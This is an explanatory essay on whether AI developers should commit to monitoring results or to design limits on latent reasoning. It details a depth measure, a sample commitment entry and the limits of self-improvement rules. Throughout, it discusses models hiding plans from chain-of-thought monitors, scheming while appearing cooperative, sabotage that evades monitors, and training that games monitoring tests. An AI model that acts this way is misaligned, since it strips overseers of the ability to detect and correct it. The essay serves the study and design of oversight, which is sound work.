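### Should the promise cover the result or the design?

In August 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, started the forum debate about whether developers should promise a result or a design. He proposed that companies use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it.

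Hubinger thought that people who disagree about latent reasoning could still agree on this rule, because those who think it harmless should expect latent-reasoning models to pass and those who think it dangerous should expect them to fail. The rule would also cover dangers unrelated to design, such as training that teaches a model to hide its plans. A developer whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

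Those who wanted a promise about design expected disputes over the tests, but they also had an objection that better tests would not remove. Tests can cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, while people who read chains of thought sometimes notice things nobody was looking for. They could lose that advantage even if a model passed every test. Some people also suspect that latent reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Testing whether monitors can catch sabotage does not address that concern.

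Participants disagreed about which kind of promise would be easier to write down. One thought the term "neuralese" was too vague for any binding rule. Another replied that a ban could precisely define, in mathematical terms, designs that let a model reason without limit before it writes, but that it is harder to define text that gradually becomes unreadable.

Astra, released the next month, gives both sides some support. After training the model, OpenAI found that its monitorability had fallen substantially, and released it anyway. Supporters of a design promise had predicted decisions like that. But several of the causes of the fall that OpenAI has since identified are unrelated to architecture, so a promise about architecture would not have prevented them.

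Larkspur should make both commitments, as one participant suggested, but they should not be equally strict. It should promise to avoid certain designs, because an evaluator can check a design before training starts. It should publish the results of its monitoring tests without promising a particular score, since a pass mark would give its staff a reason to adjust the test. If the scores fall while the company keeps its promise, readers will know that the entry is no longer enough.

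### Measuring how far a model can reason unseen

Larkspur needs a definition that separates latent-reasoning models from ordinary ones before it can promise to avoid them. Redwood Research has proposed a measure called NLS depth, adapted from work at Google DeepMind. It treats a model's computation as a network of tiny operations, each combining two numbers into one. The depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through readable text.

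Text counts as readable only if three conditions hold. The model must originally have learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must not have added invented symbols to the model's vocabulary, apart from a few with a clear meaning, such as an end-of-text marker. The developer must also not have altered the model to treat words as a code for some other kind of data.

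For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, the context length is how many tokens it can take in at once, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a model constantly adds up long lists of numbers, and the quickest way to add them is in pairs. Eight numbers become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a list of 16,384 numbers takes 14 rounds.

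A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context length of 1,048,576 has a depth of 9,300, because each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93. A long chain of thought doesn't increase the depth, because every readable token interrupts the chain of hidden operations. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps instead, nothing interrupts that chain and the depth is 1,000 times as great.

| How the model reasons | Calculation | Depth |
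|---|---|---|
| It writes a token after each pass through the layers | 100 × 93 | 9,300 |
| It goes through all its layers twice before each token | 2 × 9,300 | 18,600 |
| It takes 1,000 latent steps in a row | 1,000 × 9,300 | 9,300,000 |

No openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Almost any limit between 34,000 and 9.3 million would catch extended latent reasoning. Looped models are harder to classify. One with 60 layers that runs them all twice has the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, but its developer may be able to add more loops later.

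Greenblatt raised this problem when Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greenblatt wrote that the statement would be true even if OpenAI had built a "dial" that it had set low and could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives the example of a small research model that trained mostly with fewer than 64 loops but could use 64 effectively. Larkspur should therefore count the most loops its model can usefully run, whatever number it normally uses.

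### What the measure misses

The measure's main attraction is that anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training begins. This is also its main weakness, because the depth doesn't reflect most of what happens during training. It stays the same if reinforcement learning turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish, if graders teach the model to leave out its plans, or if better training lets the model do more in each pass.

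Redwood Research admits that the depth measure also misses one worrying change, when models that already reason at great depth switch from sending one another text to exchanging opaque internal states. The measure can also raise a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long sequences of very small calculations, and Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition of depth.

After consulting experts on the mathematics of such networks, the researcher Geoffrey Irving concluded that a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict what a model can work out. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a supporting estimate that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to complete tasks twice as long without writing anything down. On that estimate, doubling the layers would let it handle tasks about six times as long. The post's author is not very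 confident of the figure, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

Astra's results are consistent with this concern. On arithmetic puzzles that it had to solve without writing out any reasoning, Astra managed problems about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Greater depth might explain that, but so might better training.

Larkspur also has to specify how it counts operations. An earlier proposal would have allowed up to 100,000 operations in a row without readable text, and by its method GPT-3 needed about 400 to produce a token. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for the same model, which had 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context length of 2,048. A limit of 100,000 would therefore allow GPT-3 to run 250 loops by the earlier proposal's method and 12 by Redwood's.

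### A model entry

This entry is an illustration, and its limits and dates are examples of the detail an entry needs. "Depth" means Redwood's measure.

| Field | Larkspur's entry |
|---|---|
| **Direction** | We will not train general-purpose models to do extended latent reasoning, either for release or for our own use. |
| **Boundary** | This covers any general-purpose model with a depth above 12,000. We count the longest context and the most loops the model can use effectively, including after light retraining. Stored memories and messages between models count towards depth unless they are in readable text. |
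| **Exceptions** | Our safety staff may train latent-reasoning models with up to 10<sup>21</sup> calculations each to learn how to monitor them, and may study models that others have released. They must register each study with the evaluator before it starts. Nobody may use the results to build a model that breaks this entry. |
| **Reason** | We rely on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. A model that could make long plans without writing them down would remove that safeguard, and we have nothing as good to replace it. |
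| **Evidence offered** | We will publish the depth of every large model before we start training it, and the results of our monitoring tests before we use it widely. We will report any accident in which graders saw chains of thought within 30 days of discovering it. Twice a year, five named employees, including the head of our computing cluster, will sign a statement that we have kept to this entry. |
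| **Who checks** | An embedded evaluator with access to our code, job records and staff. It will publish its verdict and describe anything we did not let it examine. |
| **Review date** | 1 June 2027, and every six months after that. We will consider lifting this entry if the evaluator can detect deliberately planted misbehaviour as reliably without the chain of thought as with it. |
| **Notice before withdrawal** | We will give 90 days' public notice, with reasons, before we weaken or remove this entry. We will not start any newly permitted training until the 90 days are over. |

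The limit of 12,000 is based on the assumption that Larkspur's current model is the 100-layer one, which has a depth of 9,300. Depth can therefore grow by a factor of about 1.3, which allows roughly one doubling in the length of task the model can do unseen. The entry would allow a version with 120 layers, which would have a depth of 11,160. It would forbid a version that kept 100 layers but ran 40 of them twice, because the depth would be 13,020.

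A different company would need a different figure, since some existing open models already exceed 12,000. If developers set their own limits, each might choose one just above the depth of its next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", Kahn reports. Until there is a standard, readers can judge a company's limit by how far it exceeds the depth of its current models, which is another reason to publish both figures.

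The entry covers only general-purpose models because a specialised model, such as a weather predictor, could have great depth without being able to plan sabotage. It counts unreadable memories and messages because a company could otherwise keep each pass shallow while letting the model store its unreadable reasoning for later. Notes and messages written in English remain unrestricted.

The safety exception lets Larkspur look for evidence that would justify lifting the entry. Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, a language model that passes unreadable internal states between its steps. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often work out what those states mean. Redwood Research thinks methods for interpreting such states are unlikely to replace the chain of thought completely and will probably work less well on larger models. Larkspur's safety staff could test this on released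 models and on small models of their own.

A dishonest team could hide an unregistered experiment on a small model much more easily than a large training run, so the evaluator should report on small and large models separately.

The entry requires Larkspur to report accidental grading of chains of thought, but it does not ban all training on them, because a ban would rule out some promising work. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final answer, without using a monitor that the model could learn to fool. The method helped all three models they tried it on. Each model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Larkspur could make a separate entry for training that penalises a model for revealing bad intentions.

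Larkspur does not promise to publish its models' chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum chose not to recommend publishing them, because public scrutiny could pressure companies to tidy up their models' reasoning. The evaluator can read samples privately instead. The evaluator should also design some of the monitoring tests and keep them secret because, as Cotra warns, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on the published tests.

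California's SB 53 requires no advance notice of a change, but Larkspur should put the entry in its safety framework so that the attorney general can enforce it. Ninety days' notice would give employees and customers time to object, and rivals time to decide how to respond. It would also delay Larkspur's own response if a competitor showed that latent reasoning could halve costs. Before publishing the entry, the company should decide whether it can accept that delay.

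### A direction that resists definition

Suppose Larkspur now tries to fill in the same fields for "research that speeds up self-improvement". It would have trouble defining the boundary. A faster way to multiply matrices, a cleaner set of training data or a better tool for finding bugs would each speed up the development of its next model, but such work also makes current products cheaper and safer. An evaluator could not tell from an experiment's plan whether the experiment was forbidden, because that would depend on how well it worked and what the company did with the result.

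Checking afterwards would not help much. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's records, METR could only roughly estimate the company's overall speed-up. Working out how much of any speed-up came from one project would be far harder.

Larkspur could fill in the fields for a narrower commitment, such as a promise that no AI system will change the code used to train its successor unless a named employee has approved the change. An evaluator could check the approvals, and engineers would know what the rule required of them. But the company could still automate most of its research, as long as employees kept approving the changes. Anthropic's 14-day wait similarly avoids the problem of definition by restricting one model for a fixed time, and it also leaves most of the research unrestricted.
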